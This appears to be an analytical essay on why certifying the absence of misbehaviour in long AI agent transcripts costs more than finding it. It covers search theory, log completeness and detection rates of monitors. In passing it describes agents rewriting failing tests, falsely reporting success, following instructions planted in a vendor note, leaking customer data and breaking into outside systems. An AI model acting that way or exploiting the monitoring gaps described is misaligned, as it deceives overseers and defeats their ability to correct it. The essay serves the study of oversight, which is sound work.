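# The asymmetric cost of certifying absence when overseeing long agent transcripts

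## Agent transcripts and what a reviewer is asked to establish

Transcript review means reading the record of what an AI agent did to judge whether it behaved as it should. It is done by companies that build agents, institutes that test them, and investigators after an accident. Often the reviewer is looking for a particular event, and one passage is enough to show that it happened. But a reviewer may also have to state that nothing of a certain kind happened, which no single passage can establish. Supporting such a statement takes a lot of work when the record runs to millions of words. Its reliability depends on how much of the record the reviewer read, how often the reviewer misses things that are there, and whether the record is complete.

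In *Transect*, a paper on a tool for analysing transcripts, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) use *agent* to mean an AI model that can act in some environment by using a set of tools. The model alone is a fixed set of network weights that takes in text and produces more text. Software around it, often called the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Models read and write in *tokens*, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A token averages about three quarters of a word in ordinary English, and rather less in code and log files.

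### What a transcript contains

A *transcript* is the record of an agent's run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, includes in it the task instruction, the model's reasoning and commentary, its tool calls, and the outputs that the tools return. In the Institute's tests of agents on cybersecurity puzzles, the model first received a message about its role and then the task. Each reply could include private reasoning, commentary, and a tool call. The harness ran the call and added the output to the record. The model then read the accumulated record, without its own earlier reasoning, and replied again, repeating this until the attempt ended.

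Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a fault in the way a program handles dates, to run the program's tests afterwards, and to leave the test files as they are. Somewhere in the middle of this invented transcript stand two lines:

```
tool call      run_command("pytest tests/ -q")
tool output    42 passed in 6.83s
```

The model wrote the first line, a command that starts the tests, and the computer returned the second. A long transcript holds hundreds or thousands of such pairs, with varying amounts of explanation between them. Three of the nine models in the Institute's study wrote commentary with a median of nearly 1,000 characters a message, while another left the commentary empty more than three quarters of the time. Reasoning was just as uneven. The models from one of the two developers hardly used it, although the testers had set it to "high". OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*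 reports that, in practical settings, monitoring that includes a model's reasoning outperforms monitoring its actions alone, so a reviewer is worse off when the reasoning is missing.

### Two questions about one run

Did the agent run the tests? The two lines answer that. A reviewer can search the transcript for the name of the test program, find the call and its output, and stop reading. (A careful one would also check that the agent did not change the program again afterwards.)

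The same two lines are almost no help in establishing whether the agent did anything it was not allowed to do. A reviewer would see forty-two passing tests whether the agent had repaired the fault or had rewritten the one failing test three hundred messages earlier, against instructions. Such an edit would be a *problem*, meaning an event of the kind the reviewer is looking for, such as an unauthorised action or a false report of success. The command that made the edit would be a *witness*, a passage that by itself shows that a problem occurred. Finding it would answer the question, but a reviewer who doesn't find it would like to assert an *absence claim*, a claim that no problem of a stated kind occurred within a stated scope.

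A claim of absence means very little unless it states the kind of action and the scope it covers. A reviewer could refute "The agent changed no file in the tests folder during this run" by pointing to a passage where the agent changed such a file. "The agent behaved well" is too vague to refute this way, because two reviewers could read the same command and disagree about whether it counts as bad behavior.

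Developers ask the broader question about agents that work inside their own companies. Such an agent may hold real passwords and write to the company's code, so a forbidden action does damage whether or not the task succeeds. The developer wants to know about it early, preferably before the agent continues.

Evaluators, who test models and publish the results, ask this question because a score does not show how the model got it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that two models with similar pass rates can differ in how prone they are to disruptive actions or to misreporting their progress. Its puzzle study shows how badly a pass rate can mislead when read alone as a measure of skill. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of what the model wrote in them was some version of a refusal, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. On at least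 three attempts in ten, the model had not engaged with the puzzle at all.

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A reviewer can establish each case of cheating from the passage where it occurs, but the conclusion about underperformance is an absence claim. For that conclusion, METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, which made it more confident that the monitoring results were not misleading.

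An incident investigator already knows about one problem and has to establish what else happened. In an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, no monitors were reading the models' reasoning during the evaluations concerned. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* recounts that people discovered the misbehaviour only after the models had broken into outside systems. METR's later investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts. An investigator has to find the attack in such a collection and also determine whether the other transcripts contain anything similar, which is harder.

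### How long transcripts are, and how fast they grow

The UK AI Security Institute's study covered 6,390 transcripts from models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many were more than 10,000 words long. A person could read one of those in under an hour, but the Institute's staff read only a sample by hand and used software to search the rest.

In their 2026 paper, Pilditch and colleagues examine a much longer run, in which an agent based on the model Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them once would take about 650 hours, or some sixteen working weeks. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched helper agents 79 times. The helpers produced 89% of the tokens, all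 of which a reviewer would miss by reading only the main agent's messages. Pilditch and colleagues note that some evaluations now produce billions of tokens, and reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion.

Growth in tasks is easier to measure than growth in transcripts. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, commonly 50%. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

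METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

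A time horizon measures tasks in human hours, not tokens, so transcripts may not lengthen as the horizon does. An agent may become terser, or it may split the work among many helpers that write in parallel. But longer tasks generally take more steps, and each step adds text. If transcripts lengthened at the same pace as the horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about ten times as long after a year.

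### The terms of a review

A *reviewer* is the human or AI that reads the transcript, and a *monitor* is a reviewer that is a language model. *Effort* is the amount of reading done, measured in tokens or in stretches of text. Reading the same page twice counts as twice the effort.

*Detection probability* is the chance that a review finds a problem when the transcript contains one. A *miss* is a failure to find that problem, so its probability is one minus the detection probability. Misses are normal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that monitoring a model's reasoning lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, as does every other known method of oversight.

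A *false alarm* is the opposite error, in which the reviewer flags something that is not a problem. The false-alarm rate can mean the share of problem-free stretches of text that the reviewer flags, or the share of problem-free runs in which the reviewer flags anything. A reported rate should specify the unit, because for long runs the second figure can be far higher than the first. *Prevalence* is the share of transcripts in a collection that contain a problem.

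Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Out of 200 transcripts, 10 contain a problem, so the prevalence is 5%. The reviewer finds the problem in 7 of the 10 and misses it in 3, so the detection probability is 70%. The reviewer also flags 19 of the 190 transcripts without a problem, a false alarm rate of 10%. The other 171 end in a *clean result*, meaning a review that finished without finding a problem. The 3 misses also end in clean results, and they look exactly like the other 171 in the reviewer's notes.

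In ordinary work nobody knows that there were 10 problems, so nobody can compute the 70%. Researchers get around this by placing a known problem, called a *seeded problem*, in a transcript and counting how often reviewers find it. Without such a check, a low count is ambiguous. Pilditch and colleagues had a monitor label each of their main agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity, and it labeled only two as forming hypotheses. The agent may have formed very few hypotheses, or the monitor, which could give each output only one main label, may have overlooked those that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence of absence.

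### A running example

The example used here is a run whose transcript is 1,000,000 tokens long, divided into 100 *segments* of 10,000 tokens. The reviewer reads each segment as one unit. Unless stated otherwise, the run contains at most one problem. If there is one, its witness lies wholly inside a single segment, and the reviewer does not know in advance which. The example also assumes *record completeness*, meaning that everything the agent did within the scope of the review appears in the transcript. This assumption makes the reviewer's task easier than it is in practice, because real records have gaps.

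It also leaves out problems that have no witness in any one transcript. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies an assistant that serves several customers and may leak one customer's data to another. The transcript shows the assistant stating a delivery address. If both customers' addresses look equally plausible, nothing in the text reveals whose it is. Xu makes this exact with a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaking transcripts that a monitor blocks and the share of clean ones that it approves:

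balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of clean and of leaking transcripts, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At 0, every monitor scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, however capable or careful it is. It helps to run the request again with the other customer's data changed and see whether the answer changes too. Xu's monitors reached 90.0% when they had this second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, but stayed at 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run. No amount of reading can replace the missing run, so calculations about reading effort apply only to problems that do leave a witness.

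In the example, one segment is about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and the whole run takes about 50 hours. Reading 20 segments once is an effort of 200,000 tokens. *Coverage* is effort divided by the length of what the reviewer is searching, so it is 0.2 in this case. Reading everything twice gives a coverage of 2. Coverage is not the same as the share of the transcript that someone has read, because a reviewer who reads the same 20 segments five times reaches a coverage of 1 with 80 segments unopened.

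## Why showing that nothing happened costs more than showing that something did

Suppose that the reviewer recognises every witness they read and never flags a passage that isn't one. Real reviewers do miss things, but showing absence would take more work than showing presence even if they didn't.

If a colleague tells the reviewer in the running example that the problem is in segment 62, the reviewer reads that segment and has proof after half an hour. Without the tip, the reviewer has to search. The witness is equally likely to be in any of the 100 segments, so finding it takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = 50.5 segments. If the run contains no problem, the reviewer has to read all 100, since after 99 clean segments a witness could still be in the last one.

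The more problems a run contains, the sooner a reviewer is likely to find one, but nothing similar shortens the review of a clean run. If *k* problems are scattered at random over separate segments of a 100-segment run, the reviewer finds the first after reading 101 / (*k* + 1) segments on average, or about 20 when there are four.

Computer scientists measure this difference with *certificates*. Write 1 for a segment that contains a witness and 0 for a segment that doesn't. Asking whether the run contains a problem then means computing the OR function, which equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. A certificate is a set of inputs whose values settle the answer, whatever the other inputs may be. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, define the 1-certificate complexity C⁽¹⁾ as the size of the smallest certificate for the answer 1, in the worst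 case, and C⁽⁰⁾ in the same way for the answer 0. For an OR of *n* inputs,

C⁽¹⁾(OR) = 1 and C⁽⁰⁾(OR) = *n*

A single 1 settles the matter. A list of 99 zeros out of 100 doesn't, because the last input could be either.

No reading order lets a reviewer confirm that nothing happened without opening every segment. Arora and Barak (2006) give the standard argument in *Decision Trees*, a draft textbook chapter. An opponent decides what each segment contains only when the reviewer opens it, and makes the first 99 of 100 clean. Whatever order the reviewer chose, the answer still depends on the last segment.

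Random sampling works for estimating how common something is, which is how pollsters learn about millions of people from a thousand. Twenty random segments from a transcript of 100 would give a fair idea of how often the agent's commands fail, if failures are spread through the run. But a reviewer who reads *m* random segments misses a problem that appears in only one segment with probability 1 − *m*/100, so they would have to read 95 segments to keep the chance of a miss down to 5%.

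A reviewer who is allowed more errors still has to open a large share of the segments. A result in Buhrman and de Wolf's survey covers reviewers who may be wrong a third of the time, in either direction. Such a reviewer must respond differently to a clean run and to the same run with a witness in segment 62, which requires opening segment 62 at least a third of the time. The same is true of every other segment, so the reviewer opens at least 33 of the 100 on average. Doubling the length of the transcript doubles that minimum.

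### Problems spread over several segments

In the running example, one segment contains the whole witness, but some problems exist only in a combination of steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that takes three steps, each of which might be fine alone: it reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the last step looks harmless even on inspection. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. Later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call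 a violation *local* if a reviewer can recognise it from the call and its arguments alone, and *cumulative* if the reviewer has to relate the call to earlier events.

Proving that such a problem occurred takes two or three segments instead of one. The number of combinations to rule out grows much faster:

| Segments that together show the problem | Combinations to rule out among 100 segments |
|---|---|
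| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |

A reviewer with a perfect memory could read the transcript once and make all 4,950 comparisons mentally. A monitor that can take in only ten segments at a time has to reread segments to compare them all. Each reading covers 45 pairs, so covering all 4,950 takes at least 110 readings of ten segments, or eleven times the length of the transcript.

In practice, a reviewer can often avoid most of this work by keeping track of the right facts as the run proceeds. The raw invoice rows matter only if they end up in something the agent sends. Hossain and colleagues' monitor therefore links each new file to everything the agent read to make it, and to the ancestors of those sources. When the agent tries to send a file, the monitor looks up the file's ancestors instead of rereading the run. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Volunteers who saw the full log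 in time order did worse, making unsafe approvals in 29 of 80 cases with cumulative violations and 10 of 40 with local ones, though these groups are small.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor carries even less information forward: the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, compared with 52.6% for a language model that judged each step separately. That comparison is biased in the monitor's favor, because the rules it uses to turn tool calls into risk levels also determined which runs counted as violations.

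Both monitors depend on someone having worked out beforehand which facts to carry forward. If a problem arises from a combination nobody anticipated, the numbers in the table still apply.

### The record also has to be complete

A transcript is finite, so an error-free reviewer who has read all 100 segments has checked that it contains no witness. *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir's essay on AI and computer security, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and concludes that nobody can check a universal claim, which is too strong for a transcript. However, the reviewer has not shown that the *run* contained no problem, because the agent may have done something the transcript leaves out.

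Such gaps occur in ordinary use. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records that coding agents' harnesses write with a second log kept outside the harness. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this kind, or over an argument the harness did not accept, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Because the rejected calls never ran, a record with such a gap could still support the claim that the agent changed no test file, but not the claim that it never *tried* to change one. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent, and nothing in the records revealed the gaps.

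Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, use an invented firm whose agent emails documents to work out what an absence claim requires of the record. The firm claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March was covered by a *grant*, a permission that a person had approved beforehand for that recipient and that attachment. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs the deliveries.

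An auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the logs establish a violation. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the logs captured every such email and if each of them conformed. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that is missing. Zhao and colleagues take the claim through five states of the evidence:

| What the auditor has | What follows |
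|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address | Undecidable, because a configuration contains no deliveries |
| One email on which all three logs agree | That email conforms, but the claim needs the same for every other one |
| A delivered email with no grant, and a complete log of grants | Contradicted |
| An email with no grant reference, and a lost grant log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
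| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth, which a person may have sent from the same account |

In the third case, one email is enough to refute a claim about a whole month. But that email is a violation only because a grant is missing, so proving the violation requires a complete log of grants. This is still easier than proving the original claim, because the auditor has to establish the absence of one grant for one email rather than the absence of any bad email in March.

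Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never support the March claim. Their proof assumes that the agent, or the team that runs it, may leave actions out of the log but never invents any. Suppose that every email conformed in one version of March, and that a second version differs only in one extra email, which the agent sent without a grant and left out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be false for the second version, so a rule that never gives a false verdict cannot return "supported" from that log alone.

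Signing the log doesn't help, and neither does a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Both methods protect entries that exist, and the extra email was never logged. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a harness and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

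Careful reading didn't expose the omissions either. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each record was a faithful account of its run. One model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Comparing the records with the log from outside the harness did expose the alterations. On runs for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

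In the email example, the log likewise comes from a system that the agent doesn't control, the mail gateway. Few developers seem to have such a log. Dai and colleagues found that none of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. An outside log is also no guarantee by itself, since the gateway's log would be useless if the agent could send email by another route.

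### What it costs to know that nothing is missing

A log can also be incomplete because part of it never arrived. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) study this in a system where several machines report events to one verifier. Their test case is a small surveillance swarm that a language model directs. They assume that an adversary can block or delay messages but can't forge them, and that violations show up only when the verifier combines events from at least two machines.

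Two different runs can leave the verifier with the same two messages. In one, three events occur that together amount to a violation, and the adversary jams the message about the first. In the other, only the second and third events happen. If the verifier has to answer either "violation" or "no violation" immediately, it gives the same answer for both runs and is wrong about one of them.

Kekatos and colleagues frame this as a trilemma. A monitor is *sound* if it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm, *decisive* if it never answers "unknown", and *available* if it always answers by the deadline. Under their assumptions, no monitor can be all three. A monitor that must be sound and available therefore needs "unknown" as a third answer, as does the auditor in the email example.

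Certifying absence is harder under a deadline. Someone reviewing a finished transcript can often wait, and can go back for missing parts if they still exist. A monitor that has to approve an action before the agent takes it doesn't have that time, so it must sometimes answer "unknown" or risk being wrong.

If the machines are honest, avoiding "unknown" takes little extra work. Each machine numbers its events and reports its highest number once per time window. If it reports 41 and the verifier holds events 1 to 41, nothing is missing up to that point. If no report arrives, that shows the verifier has lost contact with the machine. One such report from each machine, together with the events themselves, forms a finite certificate for a claim of absence.

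Kekatos and colleagues put the report at 24 bytes per machine per window, however much has happened. When they raised the number of events per window from 1 to 16, the event messages grew from 100 bytes to 1,312, while the report stayed the same size. They also prove that some message of this kind is unavoidable. If a machine sends nothing during a window, a sound monitor can't rule out a violation that the machine might have contributed to.

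The experiments separate the effort of confirming that the evidence is complete from the effort of examining it. Dropping the short reports but keeping every event message saved less than 7% of the traffic and led to false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks. Keeping only the short reports led to no false all-clears, but the monitor returned "unknown" in all 69 checks. Similarly, in the running example, numbered messages could show with little effort that all 100 segments are present, but the reviewer would still have to read the segments.

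Operators of large computer services face a similar question when they search their *telemetry*, the stream of status data that their software emits, and find nothing. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, let the system certify that an event did not occur only if five conditions hold:

- Every batch of data covering the period has a valid signature.
- The hash chain linking the batches is unbroken.
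- No sequence number is missing.
- The definition of the data format is available, so that the search can interpret the fields.
- The highest sequence number agrees with a checkpoint stored elsewhere.

The checkpoint guards against someone cutting off the end of the log, which would leave no gap in the numbering. He and Yu tried the rules on 60 questions about healthy services that ran next to failing ones, and in all 60 the system correctly certified that nothing had gone wrong. When they cut network connections in 30 further trials, it reported a gap or a truncated log every time instead of an all-clear.

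If all five conditions hold, an empty search shows only that the recording software observed and accepted no such event. The rules offer no protection if the software had a blind spot, an application withheld the event from it, or someone had taken over the machine.

In all three approaches, an empty search proves nothing until a separate check shows that the record is complete, but they differ in who has to be trusted. Kekatos and colleagues trust each machine to number its own events, He and Yu trust the recording software and the collector, and Zhao and colleagues trust neither the agent nor the team running it. Numbered messages may be enough for a developer who controls the harness and is worried about the agent, as long as the agent can't tamper with the harness. An outside auditor who has to consider that the developer left something out needs a log that the developer doesn't write.

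An "unknown" verdict helps only if reviewers use it. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) calls a violation supported if every run that could have produced the available records contains it, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. Removing records can then change a verdict to "unknown" but never reverse it. When Han gave a language model the records with a generic prompt, it often claimed more certainty than the records supported. Prompts that spelled out the rules largely prevented this, but the improvement only partly carried over to a workflow that others had built. Removing irrelevant records should leave the model's conclusion unchanged, and it did in all 287 of the benchmark's valid pairs, but in only 13 of 28 on that workflow.

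### When the problem is something the agent left undone

So far, the problem has been something the agent did. It can also be something the agent failed to do, such as running tests that the instructions require. This reverses which side needs the larger certificate. One tool call with its output shows that the agent ran the tests, so the agent's defender needs a certificate of size 1. The accuser needs one of size 100, because showing that the agent never ran the tests requires a reviewer to read all 100 segments and know that the record is complete. If the instructions require five steps, five passages are enough to clear the agent.

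The exact wording of the requirement can shrink the search. Suppose the agent had to run the tests after its last change to the program, and it made a change in segment 90. If segments 90 to 100 contain no later test run, the reviewer has shown a violation with eleven segments. Other cases require evidence both that something happened and that something else didn't. When an agent reports that all tests pass but never ran them, the reviewer needs only one passage to show what the agent reported, but must search everything before it to show that the report is false.

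Omissions are common. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether tool-using agents comply with a manual, ran six models in six domains. Of the compliance checks the agents failed, 58% concerned a required tool call that the agent never made. The share rises to 76% if it includes cases where an agent skipped a call that an ordering rule depended on. These shares depend on which checks the designers included, but missing calls were the largest group in every domain and for every model. Most of the forbidden calls also involved an omission, because the agent had changed something without first making the check that the manual required.

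Language models also seem to be worse at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical notes that summarise a consultation between doctor and patient. The study used pairs of notes that differed in one error and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower, where chance is 0.5. Across eight model setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. In a study the paper cites, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to language models.

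Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. Rewording the question hardly helped. Listing the facts the consultation had established and checking the note for each one helped more. This method replaces one open question about absence with many questions about presence. Even so, the more sensitive of their two versions of it flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

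These notes are short, and the model had the full consultation to compare them with. An agent transcript is far longer, and there may be no written record of what it should contain. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can spot text deleted from a document when they also have the original. The paper cautions that these deletions are simple, so a model that solved the tasks might still miss an omitted reasoning step or missing evidence.

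### How much of the asymmetry remains

Absence can be quick to show, even for forbidden actions, if someone has organised the record. Suppose the harness keeps an alphabetical list of the files the agent changed. To show that a particular test file isn't on it, a reviewer only needs to find the two neighbouring entries its name would fall between, which takes at most seven look-ups in a list of 100 names. But some program had to go through every action to build the list, and the reviewer has to trust that the list is complete and in order. A list of file names also doesn't help with questions such as whether the agent misled the user.

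Finding a problem can also take a lot of reading. Without a pointer to its location, a reviewer reads 50.5 segments on average to find a single problem, and only about twice as many, 100, to confirm that a transcript has none. The reviewer also doesn't know in advance which transcripts contain a problem. If 5% of them contain one, an error-free reviewer who stops on finding it reads 0.05 × 50.5 + 0.95 × 100 ≈ 97.5 segments per transcript on average, and nearly all of that reading is in transcripts with no problem.

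The hundredfold difference appears only after the search, when someone else wants to check the result. A reviewer who has found a problem can send a sceptical colleague one segment, but a reviewer who has found nothing can only send the whole transcript for the colleague to reread. Arora and Barak draw a rough analogy with NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" is easy to check once someone supplies the proof, however hard the proof was to find.

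So the claim applies only when a short passage can establish the problem and nobody has organised the record to make such passages stand out. In those cases, showing someone else that passage proves the problem, but proving that there was none requires the entire transcript and evidence, from a source the reviewer has reason to trust, that the transcript is complete.

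## How detection falls when transcripts grow and reading effort does not

Few reviewers can read every long transcript in full, so many reviews stop after a fixed amount of reading. How often such a review finds a problem depends largely on the ratio of that amount to the transcript's length. The mathematics for this comes from submarine hunting in the Second World War.

### The origin of search theory

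The US Navy had to find German submarines in a large ocean with a limited number of ships and aircraft. A group of scientists under Philip Morse studied how to use those ships and aircraft efficiently and issued its first technical report in May 1942. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, calls this early theory rudimentary but recalls that it led to better search plans than the Navy's intuitive tactics. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, set out the results in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. The report was still confidential when Koopman reworked part of it for an open journal as *The Theory of Search* (1957). According to Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for the nuclear submarine Scorpion in 1968.

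The theory rests on a *detection function*, which gives the probability that a given amount of effort spent searching a place will find the target, if the target is there. For a transcript, the effort is the number of tokens read.

### The random-search formula

Morse derives the usual detection function from the way people scan a scene. The eye rests on one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jumps, and takes in nothing during the jump. If each of these glimpses independently has the same small chance *g* of revealing the target, then *n* glimpses all miss it with probability (1 − *g*)ⁿ.

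The same argument works for a reviewer who dips into a transcript at random. Suppose the transcript is *L* tokens long and contains one problem. The reviewer spends an effort of *E* tokens on *n* short looks at random places, and notices the problem if a look lands on it. Each look takes in *E*/*n* tokens, which is a share *E*/(*nL*) of the transcript, so it misses the problem with probability 1 − *E*/(*nL*). Where one look lands has no effect on where the next one does, so the probabilities multiply:

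chance that all *n* looks miss = (1 − *E*/(*nL*))ⁿ

As the looks become shorter and more numerous, this approaches exp(−*E*/*L*), where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−*E*/*L*)

This is the random-search formula, and *E*/*L* is the coverage. The formula works even when the looks are not very short. In the running example, a reviewer who opens a random segment 100 times finds the problem with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%, while the formula gives 63.2%. The reviewer has read as many tokens as the transcript contains, but has opened some segments more than once and about 37 not at all.

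Morse reports that the formula also holds approximately for a person looking for one book on unordered shelves, and that such a person scans 100 to 200 books a minute. At 100 a minute, a ten-minute search would find the book 63% of the time among 1,000 books and 39% of the time among 2,000.

### Orderly reading

A reviewer who reads the segments in order and never opens one twice wastes nothing on overlaps. If *q* is the chance of noticing a problem in one reading of the segment that contains it, then up to one complete reading

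P = (share of the transcript read) × *q*

A reviewer with *q* = 0.7 who reads half the transcript has a 35% chance of finding the problem. For random reading, the chance is instead P = 1 − exp(−*qE*/*L*).

At sea, searchers struggle to keep to an orderly pattern because survivors drift and navigators make errors. A transcript stays still, and a reviewer can tick off each segment. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) treats the random-search curve as a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve. How far above it a search gets depends on the quality of each look. The manual works this out for sensors of different strengths, and its results carry over to complete readings of a transcript, if each reading has an independent chance of success:

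| Chance of noticing the problem in one reading | Complete readings | Detection, reading in order | Detection, same effort at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 25% | 4 | 68% | 63% |

Reading in order helps a careful reviewer a great deal, so the formula underestimates detection by someone who reads everything once with full attention. It is nearly right for someone who skims the whole transcript several times, because order helps a superficial reviewer very little.

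### The same effort on a longer transcript

Suppose a developer pays for 1,000,000 tokens of reading per run, and the reviewer notices any problem in the text they read (*q* = 1). As the runs get longer, the chance of finding a single problem falls:

| Transcript length (tokens) | Coverage | Detection, random reading | Detection, orderly reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 million | 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
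| 5 million | 0.2 | 18% | 20% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 20 million | 0.05 | 4.9% | 5% |

At low coverage, 1 − exp(−*E*/*L*) is almost equal to *E*/*L*, so doubling the length roughly halves the detection probability. Reading in order also loses its advantage over random looks, because a few random looks at a very long transcript hardly ever overlap. A better reading pattern therefore can't make up for transcripts growing tenfold while reading effort stays the same.

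In the run of almost 13 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues examined, reading a million tokens at random would give about a 7% chance of finding a single problem. If transcripts grew at the pace of METR's time horizons, they would be ten times as long after a year, and the amount of reading that had given a 63% chance of detection would give about 9.5%.

Turning the formula around gives the effort needed for a chosen detection probability:

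*E* = −*L* × ln(1 − P)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Random reading needs 3.0 times the transcript's length for 95% and 4.6 times for 99%. In the running example, where one complete reading takes a person 50 hours, that is about 150 and 230 hours. For a transcript of 10 million tokens it is 30 million and 46 million tokens. An error-free reviewer who reads in order needs only 0.95 and 0.99 times the length, so small differences between detection curves can hide large differences in cost.

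All these figures rise if the reviewer misses things. With *q* = 0.5, random reading takes twice the effort to reach the same detection probability. Planners can easily overestimate *q* by measuring it under good conditions. Morse recalls that wartime radar planes effectively searched a strip of sea only a half to a third as wide as the manufacturer had claimed from laboratory tests. Plans based on the manufacturer's figure would have left large gaps in the search. Likewise, a monitor's score on short, tidy test cases is a poor basis for deciding how much of a long transcript it needs to read.

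### One problem per run, or a constant rate

So far, the longer transcripts have still contained only one problem. That fits a single act of sabotage, which becomes harder to find as more ordinary work surrounds it. But an agent that habitually overstates its results, for example, has more occasions to do so in a longer run.

Suppose instead that problems occur independently at a constant rate of one per million tokens on average. The number in a run then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate. If the expected number of problems found is *m*, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − exp(−*m*). With a million tokens of random reading, a tenfold increase in length has these effects:

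| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of problems | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of finding any particular problem | 63% | 9.5% |
| Expected number found | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 47% | 61% |
| Expected number left unfound | 0.37 | 9.05 |

On a longer transcript, the reviewer's random looks overlap less, so the same amount of reading covers more distinct text and the chance of finding at least one problem goes up. That chance never exceeds 63%, because a million tokens contain one problem on average, however long the run is.

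The 61% may be enough for someone who wants to know whether an agent ever overstates its results, since one example answers that question. It is the wrong figure for an absence claim, because it measures how often the review will refute the claim, and it rises only because there are more problems to find. If a developer reported that the review had become more sensitive, going from 47% to 61%, they would be describing a review that now misses about 24 times as many problems.

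A clean result doesn't reduce that number. In 39% of reviews of the longer transcript, the reviewer finds nothing, and on average the run still contains 9.05 problems. Under these assumptions, the text the reviewer read carries no information about problems in the text they didn't read. (If the reviewer didn't know the rate beforehand, a clean result would be some evidence that it is lower than they feared.)

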